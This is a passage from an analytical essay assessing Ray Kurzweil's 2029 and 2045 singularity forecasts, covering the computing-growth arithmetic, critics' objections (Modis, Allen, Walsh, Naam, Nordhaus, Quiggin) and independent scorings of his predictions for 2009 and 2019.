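Kurzweil thought machines would have advantages even at the first step, because they share skills, remember accurately and always run at full capacity. But he did not date the singularity to the early 2030s, because the change would not yet be "a profound expansion of our intelligence". Machines that matched humanity's computing power would add a great deal to human thought without dwarfing it, while a billion times as much computing power would make the biological part of that thought negligible. He gave the same reason in an interview with WNYC Studios, calling the billionfold increase "such a profound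 transformation that we call it a singularity".

### How fast computing would have to improve

Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings. Kurzweil allows 12 to 15 years for them, so price-performance would have to double every five to six months. It was doubling about once a year when he wrote, by his account.

Kurzweil's law includes a rising growth rate, but his other figures imply a slower rise. His 2001 dates leave 26 years between $1,000 buying the computing capacity of one human brain and $1,000 buying that of all human brains. That is a ten-billionfold increase, or one doubling about every nine months. He also wrote that if he had underestimated the brain's capacity by a factor of a thousand, the singularity would come about eight years later. The delay would be about 15 years for a factor of a million and about 21 for a billion. In a later chapter, he gives the corresponding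 delays in reaching brain capacity as nine, 17 and 24 years. At these rates, a billionfold improvement starting in 2031 would take 21 to 24 years, which puts the singularity between 2052 and 2055.

A remark in the book may explain the mismatch. Kurzweil says special-purpose chips and borrowed computers would probably raise the early-2030s figure from 10¹⁷ to about 10²⁰ cps for $1,000. If his mid-2040s figure includes those gains, the amount has to double only 20 times between the two dates, once every seven to nine months, which is close to his usual pace. But then a year's purchases in the early 2030s would already total 10²⁹ cps, a thousand times the capacity of all human brains, and the first step would no longer mark when machines match that capacity.

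The table below keeps Kurzweil's thresholds and starts in 2031 with 10¹⁷ cps for $1,000, but holds the doubling time constant. The first row uses the doubling time needed to reach his 2045 date, and the second uses the one implied by his other figures. His more recent estimate of the doubling time is about 16 months. The three columns show the effect of making the brain estimate 100 times smaller or larger.

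| Doubling time | Brain at 10¹⁴ cps | Brain at 10¹⁶ cps | Brain at 10¹⁸ cps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 months | 2042 | 2045 | 2048 |
| 9 months | 2048 | 2053 | 2058 |
| 12 months | 2054 | 2061 | 2068 |
| 16 months | 2062 | 2071 | 2080 |
| 24 months | 2078 | 2091 | 2104 |

A factor of 100 in Kurzweil's brain estimate is between six and seven doublings. At the pace he needed for 2045, that moves the date by only three years, so he was right that critics of the estimate could not change the forecast much. At 16 months per doubling it moves the date by nine years, and at 24 months by 13.

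The doubling time affects the date far more. Changing it from 5.6 to 16 months delays the singularity by 26 years, even if every other number in the calculation is correct. Starting from the higher figure of 10²⁰ cps gives earlier dates, but constant doubling times of 12, 16 and 24 months still lead to 2051, 2058 and 2071. The date of 2045 therefore requires growth that keeps accelerating until the 2040s. By 2023, actual prices were already about a hundredfold behind Kurzweil's schedule, according to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025). The calculation also leaves out the electricity that 10³⁵ cps would need.

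### The billionfold threshold and yearly output

AI Impacts found no reason for the billionfold threshold but suggests that it might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. A forecast of "by 2045 at the latest" would be more defensible, but Kurzweil did not make it. Letters from Prometheus also found no explanation for choosing a billion over a million or a trillion. Elsewhere in the 2005 book, Kurzweil himself describes the singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions".

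The choice of threshold seemed to matter little in 2005 because Kurzweil expected such rapid growth. At 5.6 months per doubling, a threshold of a million puts the singularity in 2040 and a threshold of a trillion puts it in 2050. At 16 months, the same thresholds give 2058 and 2084. With slower growth, this arbitrary choice determines whether the singularity falls within the lifetime of most people now alive.

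AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil compares the wrong quantities. He counts the computing that people buy in one year, but the brains he compares it with are a total stock, so he should have counted all the machines in use. The correction turns out to be small, and it makes his date earlier. If yearly output doubles every year and no machine wears out, the total stock is

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2

times the latest year's output. The stock therefore reaches any threshold one year before the yearly output does. With a 16-month doubling time it gets there not quite two years earlier, and with 24 months about three and a half. AI Impacts itself thinks the two quantities are probably similar in practice if hardware lasts only a few years.

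A more serious objection to Kurzweil's comparison of machines with people is that machines can have some advantages over brains without being better overall, as AI Impacts points out. A computer with perfect memory might still be worse at deciding what to work on, and in that case 10²⁶ cps of hardware would be less useful than 10²⁶ cps of brains. Kurzweil lists the advantages of machines but doesn't estimate what they might lack.

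A 2011 study by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, cited in Letters from Prometheus, gives Kurzweil's total some independent support. They estimated that the world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007, so the doubling time fell from about 16 months to 12. If that acceleration continued, yearly output would reach 10³⁵ operations per second by the mid-2040s, as Kurzweil calculated. But Letters from Prometheus calls it doubtful that a trend from those 21 years can be extended so far ahead. The totals also grew partly because people bought more computers, which is a separate trend from the price-performance Kurzweil used.

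### Software by copying the brain

Kurzweil proposed to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. In 1992 he was already describing the brain as a proven design that engineers could copy. The company Synaptics had made a chip that imitated the wiring of the retina, and he expected researchers to work inward from there, finding out what each region does and writing software that does the same. They would need only the general pattern of connections, not the exact position of every nerve fiber.

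Kurzweil argued that modeling the brain should not be too hard because its design takes up little information. He put the amount at 30 to 100 million bytes, the size of the compressed human genome and smaller than some commercial programs. Recording the full state of an adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but he attributed most of this to repetition, chance and learning. The cerebellum, for example, contains more than half of the brain's neurons, yet a small number of genes describe its four cell types and a wiring pattern that repeats billions of times. He also argued that a brain region can be simpler to model than a single neuron, just as an engineer can describe a circuit that multiplies numbers without mentioning the physics of transistors.

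The genome argument has two weaknesses. Kurzweil compares the brain to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed picture produced by a formula of a few characters. But reverse engineering has to recover the formula from the picture, which can be hard even when the formula is known to be short. The genome also contains instructions for growing a brain that then learns for twenty years, so the builders of a copy would have to supply the learning too.

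Kurzweil based the timing on how fast brain research was improving. He reported that working models existed for a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected a detailed understanding of all of them within two decades. The resolution by volume of scanners that work from outside the skull was doubling every year.

AI Impacts complained that Kurzweil never turned this progress into years, but the conversion is possible for the scanners. In 2005, functional MRI, which tracks oxygen in the blood, could resolve details one to three millimeters across. To get from one millimeter to ten micrometers, roughly the size of a neuron's body, a scanner must improve a millionfold by volume. That takes 20 doublings. At one doubling a year, scanners would get there in 2025, which fits his forecast of effective software models by the mid-2020s. But Kurzweil places most of the brain's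 computing in the connections between neurons, which are about one micrometer across or smaller. Resolving those would take at least ten more doublings, which moves the date to 2035 at the earliest.

To get around this, Kurzweil proposed scanning the brain from inside, using robots the size of blood cells that would travel through its capillaries and record the connections at close range. He expected them to be practical by 2030, too late to help with a machine due in 2029. The 2029 date therefore works only if researchers can learn the brain's principles from much coarser data. Even detailed scans would not guarantee that understanding. Kurzweil assumed that models would follow soon after the data, which the Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen later disputed.

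The 2001 essay also mentions a way to develop the software without scanning the brain. Kurzweil suggested training large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand written language, and then having them read all of the world's literature. He expected computers to be reading on their own by the 2010s. He considered copying the brain more compelling, but developers built the language models of the 2020s in a way much closer to the reading approach.

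## Objections that growth slows and software lags, 2002 to 2026

Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on computing continuing to accelerate and on software arriving soon after the hardware. Critics have disputed both assumptions since 2002, first with competing growth curves and later with arguments about brains, research and the economy.

### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, whose turning points Kurzweil replotted, published his logistic fit in 2002 and defended it two decades later in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024). He uses 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet, each an average of related events from thirteen lists. He assumes that all of them are equally important, and that importance equals the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is then

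ΔC = I ÷ ΔT

where I is the same for every milestone and ΔT is the number of years to the next. A short gap therefore means a large jump in complexity. Modis added up the jumps and fitted curves to the total, with the number of the milestone on the horizontal axis instead of the year. The logistic curve puts the 28th milestone, the internet in 1995, at 50.1 percent of the ceiling. From there the gaps should lengthen again.

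| Milestone | Year, logistic fit | Year, exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields, and that the 2078 milestone could be teleportation or the creation of life. He argues that nothing since 1995 compares with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, although the exponential fit required five such events by 2021.

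Modis's exponential curve did fail, but that doesn't count against Kurzweil's forecast, because he took 2045 from the price of computing. The curve grows by a fixed percentage per milestone, so each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the one before, and infinitely many milestones fit in before about the end of 2021. Plotted against calendar time, the curve is a hyperbola. Its failure is a reason to doubt other dates found by fitting hyperbolas to lists of turning points, such as Korotayev's 2029.

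The evidence for the S-curve depends on the last gap between Modis's milestones. From the Renaissance on, the gaps are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. Each of the first three is less than half the one before it, but the last is only slightly shorter than the third. Modis finds that the two curves fit about equally well except at the final point. If he had added a milestone in 1975 for the microprocessor and the personal computer, the last three gaps would be 50, 25 and 20 years, and most of the slowdown would disappear.

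Both curves therefore depend on the choice of milestones. Modis answers that he can drop the cosmic milestones, or everything before humans, without changing the fit much. He is right, but the choice between the curves depends on the recent milestones. Historians may eventually count the arrival of capable AI in the early 2020s as a milestone. The gap after the internet would then be about 28 years, twice what the exponential fit predicts and ten years less than the logistic fit predicts.

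Modis also has a physical reason to expect the complexity of the human world to peak. He compares it to cream mixing into coffee, where the pattern is simple at first, complicated halfway through and simple again at the end. But a cup of coffee is a closed system, and he accepts that the world his milestones describe is an open one. As long as energy keeps flowing in from the sun, physics doesn't require complexity to peak now.

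### Huebner's inventions per head

In 2005 the American physicist Jonathan Huebner counted important events listed in a history of science and technology and found that their number per head of world population had peaked in 1873. Patents per head in the United States had peaked in 1915. He fitted a curve with a ceiling and estimated that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit and would reach 95 percent in 2038.

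Kurzweil called Huebner's list of events arbitrary. That is fair, but Kurzweil's own charts are open to the same criticism. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* argues that he picked technologies that improved exponentially and left out the many that did not.

Dividing by population is a bigger problem. The world had about 1.4 billion people in 1873 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so the number of inventions per year could have risen even if the rate per head fell by three quarters. Americans were also receiving more patents per head by the late 2010s than in 1915, but patent law and company habits changed so much in between that neither the earlier fall nor the recovery is good evidence about invention.

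Huebner's question still matters for Kremer's and Solomonoff's feedback loops, which weaken if each mind contributes less as the easy ideas run out.

### Allen, Kurzweil and the complexity brake

The best-known argument about software came from Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves, who wrote in MIT Technology Review in October 2011 that the singularity was not near. They pointed out that the law of accelerating returns describes the past, and that such laws "work until they don't". They also argued that better hardware would only run existing software faster. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long extracts from their article and Kurzweil's reply.

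According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, developers could get the software by understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of these to succeed by 2045. Duplicating the brain would still require understanding it, because a scan shows where the parts are but not how each one behaves. He also thought AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch and showed no sign of exponential progress.

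Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step is harder. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their contrast between a computer, which has billions of identical transistors, and the brain, in which evolution and the environment have refined every circuit separately.

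Kurzweil replied on October 19 in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had cited only Kurzweil's 2001 essay and had apparently not read his 2005 book. He compared technology to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the behavior of the whole is highly regular. He thought Allen's phrase "until they don't" applied to particular technologies, such as vacuum tubes, but not to the overall trend.

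Kurzweil again argued that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every brain circuit, so the brain must be highly repetitive. He now pointed to about a billion similar pattern recognizers in the cortex. He accepted that experience adds much more information, but said AI systems can learn too. He also denied wanting to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He had long held that knowledge of the brain was "also growing exponentially", as he put it in Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, and on that view science would advance faster than the brake could slow it.

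The comparison with a gas is weak because physicists know how molecules move and can repeat an experiment as often as they like, while there is only one history of technology. Kurzweil had better evidence about scanning the brain than about understanding it, but Allen offered no measurements. AI Impacts found Allen's claims too qualitative to show that slow progress would miss a particular date. On brain science alone, Allen has been closer to the truth. *5 unsolved mysteries about the brain*, from the Allen Institute, which he founded, includes the question of what the brain is made of, because scientists are still far from understanding all its types of cells.

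Allen and Kurzweil had both expected AI software to depend on progress in brain science, but that progress turned out not to matter much. Developers built the AI of the 2020s by training large neural networks, which means adjusting billions of numbers, a little at a time, to improve the network's output. The idea of an artificial neuron came from biology, but developers didn't need a map of the brain or a theory of human thought.

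Allen listed the route that worked, building from scratch, but dismissed it. The complexity brake slows people who are trying to understand something, but training produces a capable system that its makers do not understand. Within days of Allen's article, Lincoln Cannon's *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) argued that engineers can simulate systems they cannot explain, though he expected them to do it by scanning. Kurzweil was right that software would not lag hopelessly behind hardware. But he had timed its arrival by the progress of brain science, so the success of trained networks doesn't support that part of his calculation.

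### Whether machines can keep improving themselves

Walsh expected superhuman AI but argued against the next step, runaway improvement. In his view, faster chips alone don't make a machine smarter, just as a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Intelligence may also have a ceiling, and nobody knows whether it lies far above the human level. Some problems of size n take 2ⁿ steps, so doubling a computer's speed lets it handle a problem only one unit larger, and exponential progress in hardware gives only linear progress in results. Walsh notes that programs often get around this with good approximations. People face the same difficulty, so it doesn't keep machines from surpassing them.

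He also saw no reason why the human level should be the tipping point. That level matters, even if humans are not special, because humans do AI research. Machines that match them can join in, and companies can then add researchers by buying machines instead of waiting twenty years for people to be trained.

One of Walsh's strongest arguments, in his view, was that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at learning. By 2016 deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but people had made every advance in deep learning itself. The argument has held up poorly because AI now writes much of the code that goes into its successors, though how much this speeds up research is still in dispute.

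His argument from diminishing returns has lasted better. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the last one did, the total gain stays below a fixed limit, however many generations there are. For example, if the first gain is half the starting level, intelligence never more than doubles.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, worked out a similar case in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Suppose that designing a mind N times as intelligent takes N² times the ability. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can then design one √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40 percent. The new AI can add only 19 percent, and all the gains together come to one doubling. With an exponent k in place of 2, the total gain is 2^(1/(k − 1)):

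| Exponent k | Total gain in intelligence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 4 times |
| 1.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | unlimited |

Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless k is very close to 1. But at 1.1 the gain is a thousandfold, which most people would call a singularity even though it stops. Nobody has measured k. The model also leaves out time and accumulated knowledge. In it, a team of constant ability can never improve on its first machine, while real engineers have improved chips for sixty years without becoming any smarter. Naam has kept to his conclusion, and argued in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion was not imminent, according to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

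The philosopher David Thorstad argues from historical data that ideas get harder to find. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* gives Moore's law as an example. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put far more money and people into research. Thorstad uses an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity fell eighteenfold. He accepts that AI could speed up research, but he expects it to meet the same diminishing returns.

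The eighteenfold drop in research productivity was spread over more than twenty doublings, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. In Solomonoff's feedback loop, a doubling of computing power per dollar also doubles the number of machine researchers that a fixed budget buys. Twice as many researchers can do 14 percent more work in much less time, so progress would still accelerate.

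Thorstad's figure therefore explains why human researchers have not produced an explosion, but it doesn't show that machines could not produce one. However, the calculation assumes that machines can replace everything used in research, including laboratories, test runs and chip factories. Chips are also a favorable case, because Bloom and colleagues found much steeper diminishing returns in the economy as a whole, relative to the progress achieved.

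### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If a singularity were approaching, economic statistics might show it in advance. The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He defined the singularity as a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy. He thought the key question was how easily information could replace conventional inputs such as labor.

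Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for output is

Y = [a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·(A·K)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where L is labor, K is capital such as computers, A is how productive the capital is, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, the supply of labor limits output however cheap computers become. If σ is above 1, capital can take over. Output then becomes roughly proportional to A·K, and since part of the output goes into new capital, the growth rate rises along with A.

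In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a simulation in which Nordhaus held labor constant, let A grow by 10 percent a year and set σ at 1.25. Growth accelerated even though the pace of innovation stayed the same. This singularity is much gentler than Good's because machines don't have to invent anything.

Nordhaus then checked what the model implies against data, mostly for the United States.

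| Indicator | Expected before a singularity | Found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on products that computing makes cheaper | takes a growing share | no clear rise | failed |
| Productivity growth | speeds up | slowing | failed |
| Capital's share of income | rises toward 100 percent | rising slowly | passed |
| Price of capital goods | falls faster and faster | falling slowly outside computing | failed |
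| Capital relative to output | rises | falling slightly | failed |
| Information's share of all capital | rises toward 100 percent | rising slowly | passed |
| Wage growth | speeds up | slowing | failed |

Futurism therefore counts two indicators out of seven in favor. Hanson reports that the data rejected four predictions out of six, which is the same result without the test of spending. Only the two indicators that passed can give a date, since the others were moving the wrong way or hardly at all. At the pace Nordhaus observed, both would need about a century or more, and he concluded that the singularity would not come before 2100, according to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*

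The tests provide good evidence against claims that the takeoff has already begun. Around 2001 Kurzweil argued that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation plotted growth from 2002 to 2024 and found no obvious increase over the old trend.

The date of 2100 is much less secure, because Nordhaus extended slow trends from a period when computers could not do most jobs at any price. If AI learned to do those jobs, σ itself would change, perhaps within a few years, and the earlier statistics would have shown almost no sign of it. His tests could detect a gradual drift toward a singularity, but the forecasters who expect human-level AI to cause one predict a more abrupt change.

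### Quiggin and the demand for computing

The Australian economist John Quiggin asked a related question ten years before Nordhaus. His *Singularity draft review* (2005) dismissed most of Kurzweil's 2005 book but took the growth of computing seriously, and asked what people would do with a thousandfold increase in computing over twenty years. They might do the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case computing would shrink to a negligible part of the economy. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they had in photography and music, and those activities would then improve as fast as computers. He wrote that technical progress in communications had jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990.

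Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, or how strongly purchases respond to price. With an elasticity of ε, each halving of the price multiplies the quantity people buy by 2^ε and their total spending by 2^(ε − 1). Ten halvings quadruple spending if the elasticity is 1.2 and cut it to a quarter if the elasticity is 0.8. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because growth continues at its usual rate of about 3 percent only if the elasticity stays very close to 1.

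Quiggin guessed that it was slightly above 1. A reader of his earlier post, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), objected that it had to be well above 1, since computing had spread from a few government machines in the 1940s to cars and phones. Quiggin suggested that weather forecasting might explain why it stayed low. Each equal improvement in a forecast requires multiplying the computing power, so even rapidly falling prices bring only steady gains. The reasoning is the same as in Walsh's argument about hard problems, but it concerns the whole economy.

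Quiggin reissued the review on October 19, 2026, as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle that puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power". The figure is a joke about a technology that never seems to get any closer, and he gives no calculation for it. Taken literally, it would mean 2046.

The joke was out of date in mathematics within weeks. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which he found with the company's AI, Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof by computer the next day. Programming has changed almost as much. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Claude, moved a program of about 535,000 lines to another language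 in 11 days.

These results don't refute Quiggin's argument about demand, which concerns how far AI spreads rather than how good it is at its best. When Quiggin (2026) reposted the review on November 29 in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he accepted that AI might radically transform coding and mathematics while leaving other fields largely unaffected, in which case most of the money going into giant data centers would be lost. He found this a bit more plausible than AI taking over the economy, and linked to a chart by the investor Paul Kedrosky of spending on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge. That spending has leveled off while prices fall, which suggests that the elasticity of demand is about 1, on the knife-edge. The true figure may be lower, because the models also improved, which should have raised demand even at the old prices.

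In coding and mathematics, an AI gets fast and reliable feedback because a computer can run a test or check a proof in seconds. Many other fields lack this advantage, and a new drug or bridge can take years to evaluate. That supports Quiggin's guess that other fields will change more slowly. But the two fields he concedes also make up a large part of AI research. An intelligence explosion could begin there while demand for computing in the rest of the economy was still flat, so the price of tokens would be a poor guide to when it might happen.

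## How dated technology forecasts have turned out

The years 2029 and 2045 are still ahead, but Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, makes many predictions about life in 2009 and 2019, in enough detail for other people to check. He based them on the same law of accelerating returns as his later dates, so they are the closest thing to a test of his method.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

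In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) judged 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a year or two, which brought his count of successes to 127, or 86 percent. He rated 17 as partially correct and three as wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized an independent assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He split them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Eighteen people signed up, and nine of them submitted a total of 531 assessments, according to *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*. Each volunteer rated the statements in a random order, so nobody could pick the easy ones. They judged whether a statement had come true in the United States by 2011, which gave Kurzweil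 two extra years.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong reported that 42 percent of assessments rated Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true, and 46 percent rated them false or weakly false. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, judged the predictions more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, with 34 raters and 3,078 assessments. Half of those assessments rated the prediction false rather than weakly false.

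| Scoring | Statements | Raters | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil himself | 147 | 1 | 86% | 12% (partially correct) | 2% |
| 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 9 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 171 | not stated | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, Armstrong's volunteers | 105 | 34 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts came true a little over half as often as his ten-year forecasts. The two sets contain different predictions, so the longer time span may not be the only reason for the difference.

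Some readers of the results thought that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but ten years early, which would make most of the 2019 batch true in 2029. Others thought that things happen at half the speed he expects, which would make most of it true in 2039. The same corrections would move the singularity he forecast in 2005 from 2045 to 2055 or 2085. Nobody has shown that his errors follow either rule, and his score should rise over time anyway, because most of the statements describe changes that people are unlikely to undo.

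### Why the scores differ

Near misses explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's 86 percent and the 42 percent from Armstrong's raters. Kurzweil's 12 "essentially correct" predictions add only eight points to his score, and Armstrong's raters also allowed for a delay of two years. How each man divided the text into predictions doesn't explain much either. Kurzweil has given two counts of his predictions for 2009, 147 and 108, and considered 102 of the 108 correct. Armstrong's list has 172 statements, 25 more than Kurzweil's longer count. Even if all 25 were failures that Kurzweil had left out, 127 successes out of 172 would still be 74 percent.

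Most of the gap comes from how generously the rater interprets the wording. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he marked this correct because people carry phones in their jacket pockets and clip music players to their sleeves. When he rated his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, he counted cameras and music players as computers. He also included the printer on the desk to get close to a dozen computers "on and around" a typical person's body.

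Armstrong told his raters to give no benefit of the doubt and to ask what a reader in 1999 would have expected. That standard is better for people who use forecasts, because they have to act before they know which reading will come true. But strict raters make mistakes too. One critic called Kurzweil's prediction of displays that project images directly onto the eye false, although several companies were already making such displays.

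How near misses are graded affects single forecasts more than the totals. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. When he graded himself, the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of that speed, and IBM planned to switch on one in 2012 that would meet the target. He thinks a delay like this is unimportant because his critics say he is wrong by decades or centuries. In a film he made, an AI fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033, and he asks whose vision of the future would then have been correct.

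A dated forecast is a claim about timing, so an error of a few years matters more than it would in a general vision of the future. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil says he began studying technology trends because so many companies fail by launching at the wrong time. For a company, three years can be the difference between success and bankruptcy.

How a prediction is divided into statements also affects what a percentage means. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's raters marked the first half false and the second half true. The prediction counts as one success out of two if you split it and as a failure if you don't. A stricter reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20 percent.

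Many of the predictions also depend on one another. If a forecaster predicted the speed of computers for each of a thousand successive minutes, nearly all the predictions would succeed or fail together. Kurzweil's 147 predictions therefore amount to far fewer than 147 separate tests of his method. Armstrong thought that getting even 30 percent right was much better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific and bold. But no one collected rival predictions in 1999 to compare with Kurzweil's.

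### Hits in computing, misses elsewhere

Kurzweil's most accurate forecasts have been about computers, especially software. In the 1980s he predicted that a machine would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He also foresaw a worldwide network connecting people to one another and to human knowledge. Some of his predictions for 2019 about speech recognition and translation came true only a few years before the deadline. He also expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, which few people would have guessed from the software of 1999.

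His predictions about materials did much worse. He thought many computers would run on three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but chipmakers still use silicon. Armstrong's raters were unanimous on only five of the 105 statements for 2019, all of which they rated false. These five are about virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images, or a simulated sense of touch so convincing that doctors would use it to examine patients remotely.

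Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that medicine had just become an information technology, and that the scale and precision of biological simulators were doubling every year. One reader who had graded the earlier batch of predictions thought Kurzweil tended to overestimate how much hardware and biology would change. After skimming the 2019 predictions, the reader thought this seemed even more true of them. Doctors can use a simulator to find a possible treatment quickly, but they still have to try it on patients and wait for the results.

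Adoption of a technology depends on what people want as well as what is possible. Kurzweil expected most classes and meetings to take place remotely by 2019. Schools and offices had owned the necessary equipment for years, but people preferred to meet in person and did so until the pandemic stopped them in 2020. *Futurism's Track Record* describes a similar pattern among earlier futurists, who predicted what would be feasible far better than when it would arrive or how it would change society.

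This uneven record supports Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI better than his 2045 date for the singularity. Human-level AI depends mainly on computing and software, where his forecasts have been most accurate. The singularity as he defines it also requires people to merge with machines, which would take new medicine, probably robots the size of blood cells, and many willing patients.

### Predictions that AI is twenty years away

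Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Experts made 62 of those 95, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year by which the forecaster thought human-level AI was 50 percent likely if they gave one.

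The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Their most common forecast was 16 to 25 years from the time of writing, which 21 of the 62 experts (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 non-experts (39 percent) chose. The old joke that AI is always twenty years away is therefore partly true, although about two thirds of the forecasts fell outside that range. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern of waiting times.

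Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and the data did not support it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They concluded that there was no sign of experts adding anything. That goes a little beyond the data, since two groups can give the same spread of dates even if one has better reasons, and most of the dates had not yet come due. The clustering still counts against the forecasts, because someone who says "twenty years" every year will eventually be right. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the people who predicted it in 2010 will look wise, although others used the same reasoning in 1970 and were wrong. Kurzweil has avoided this habit by keeping to 2029 since 1999, so the wait has shrunk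 from thirty years to about three.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected the forecasts to do poorly, because experts become good at tasks that give them quick feedback, and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive. They also distinguished progress that comes from steady work from progress that needs a new idea, and said people can forecast the first kind fairly well. Forecasts based on computer speed assume that steady work is enough, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters never defended this assumption. Their example of an unpredictable idea was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they wrote in 2012 was probably not close, given the problem's age. Alpöge found a proof with Claude 14 years later.

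### Long-range forecasts in general

A larger record of old forecasts might show how far to trust a date several decades away. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such a record for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he covered forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them.

Many forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without explaining what would count as one. Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, because later statistics used different age groups. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each a 50 percent chance,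 but overconfident if they gave each 90 percent.

A high accuracy score means little without a comparison, since anyone can be right by predicting the obvious. Few forecasters had much reason to be careful, because hardly anyone planned to check the results. When one method beat another, the studies could seldom show why. Muehlhauser was also unsure how far these findings applied to his own organization's forecasts.

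The retrospective studies Muehlhauser found disagree widely. Fye and colleagues, in 2013, found evidence that long-term forecasts did worse than random guessing, but he was not convinced by how they defined a random guess. Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up study by Mullins, published in 2018. The study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year, which led to odd verdicts, and Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from it. An article in War on the Rocks puts the success rate of forecasts about military technology at about 70 to 80 percent.

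In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the year 2000. Their list, which appeared in the book *The Year 2000*, is the most useful comparison with Kurzweil's forecasts. In 2002, Richard Albright had eight experts rate the list, and they judged about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, inferred from the book's wording that Kahn and Wiener had probably expected 90 to 95 percent to be accurate.

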